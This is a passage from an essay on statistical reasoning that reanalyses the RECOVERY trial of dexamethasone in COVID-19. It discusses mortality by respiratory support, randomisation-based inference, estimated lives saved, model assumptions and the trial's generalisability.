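| Ventilator | 95 of 324 (29.3%) | 283 of 683 (41.4%) | 0.64 (0.51–0.81) |
| Oxygen only | 298 of 1,279 (23.3%) | 682 of 2,604 (26.2%) | 0.82 (0.72–0.94) |
| Neither | 89 of 501 (17.8%) | 145 of 1,034 (14.0%) | 1.19 (0.92–1.55) |
| All patients | 482 of 2,104 (22.9%) | 1,110 of 4,321 (25.7%) | 0.83 (0.75–0.93) |

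Spiegelhalter uses this trial in his Scientific American essay to argue that scientific probabilities rest on subjective assumptions. He writes that dexamethasone lowered the age-adjusted daily risk of death for patients on ventilators by 29%, with an interval of 19% to 49%. That interval belongs to the rate ratio of 0.64, a reduction of 36%. The 29% figure is the death rate in the dexamethasone group, and also equals the unadjusted reduction in the 28-day risk.

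He argues that the P value and the interval depend on false assumptions, including that all patients in a group had the same underlying probability of surviving. He adds that the evidence is strong enough for this to make little difference. Some of the conclusions don't need the assumption.

The first conclusion is that dexamethasone made a difference to at least some patients on ventilators. The reasoning is the same as for the eight patients whom doctors allocated by lot. Of the 1,007 patients on ventilators, 378 died. If the drug had made no difference to anyone, allocating 324 of the 1,007 to dexamethasone at random would have put about 122 of the 378 deaths in that group on average. There were only 95, and the probability of 95 or fewer would have been about 0.0001, close to the P value that Spiegelhalter quotes. The conclusion holds even if patients had unequal risks or those in the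 same hospital had similar outcomes.

Anna can estimate how many lives the drug would have saved if all 1,007 patients had received it. The population is finite, and the missing observations are each patient's outcome under the other treatment. She can predict them by applying her thumbtack rule separately to the two groups. She expects 296 deaths if everyone had received dexamethasone and 417 if nobody had. The difference is 121, with a 95% interval of about 75 to 167. She has to regard the patients within each group as exchangeable, but she doesn't need to think that they shared a common risk of death.

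Her interval is probably too narrow. It treats a patient's outcome with the drug as unrelated to their outcome without it, but the sickest patients were probably at high risk of dying either way. The usual formula for a difference between two proportions avoids this assumption and gives an interval of roughly 60 to 180.

The regression that produced the rate ratio of 0.64 also assumes that dexamethasone multiplies the daily death rate by the same factor throughout the 28 days and for ventilated patients of every age. It does allow older patients a higher death rate. If the ratio varied between patients, 0.64 would still be a reasonable summary of the group, but not a measure of how much the drug reduced any particular patient's risk.

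The ratio clearly varied between the three kinds of patient, so the overall figure of 0.83 is not a single effect of dexamethasone. The overall fall in the death rate, 2.8 percentage points, depends on the mix of patients, only 16% of whom were on ventilators. In a hospital where half were on ventilators and half on oxygen alone, the same results would imply a fall of about 7.5 points.

The researchers also changed their analysis after seeing some of the data. By chance, the patients assigned to dexamethasone were on average 1.1 years older than the others, so the researchers added an adjustment for age that wasn't in their first plan. Lindley's warning about choosing a model after looking at the data applies here, but they published the results with and without the adjustment, and the two were similar.

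As in the trial with eight patients, the lottery doesn't justify applying the results to anyone new, and these patients joined before any vaccine existed. The evidence from elsewhere is weaker than it may seem. Horby and colleagues write that a later analysis of seven trials confirmed their findings, but *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients* notes that the six other trials it cites found no difference in deaths and that the combined result depended heavily on RECOVERY.

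The dose matters too. *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)* reports the later finding that higher doses harmed patients who had low oxygen levels but weren't receiving ventilatory support.
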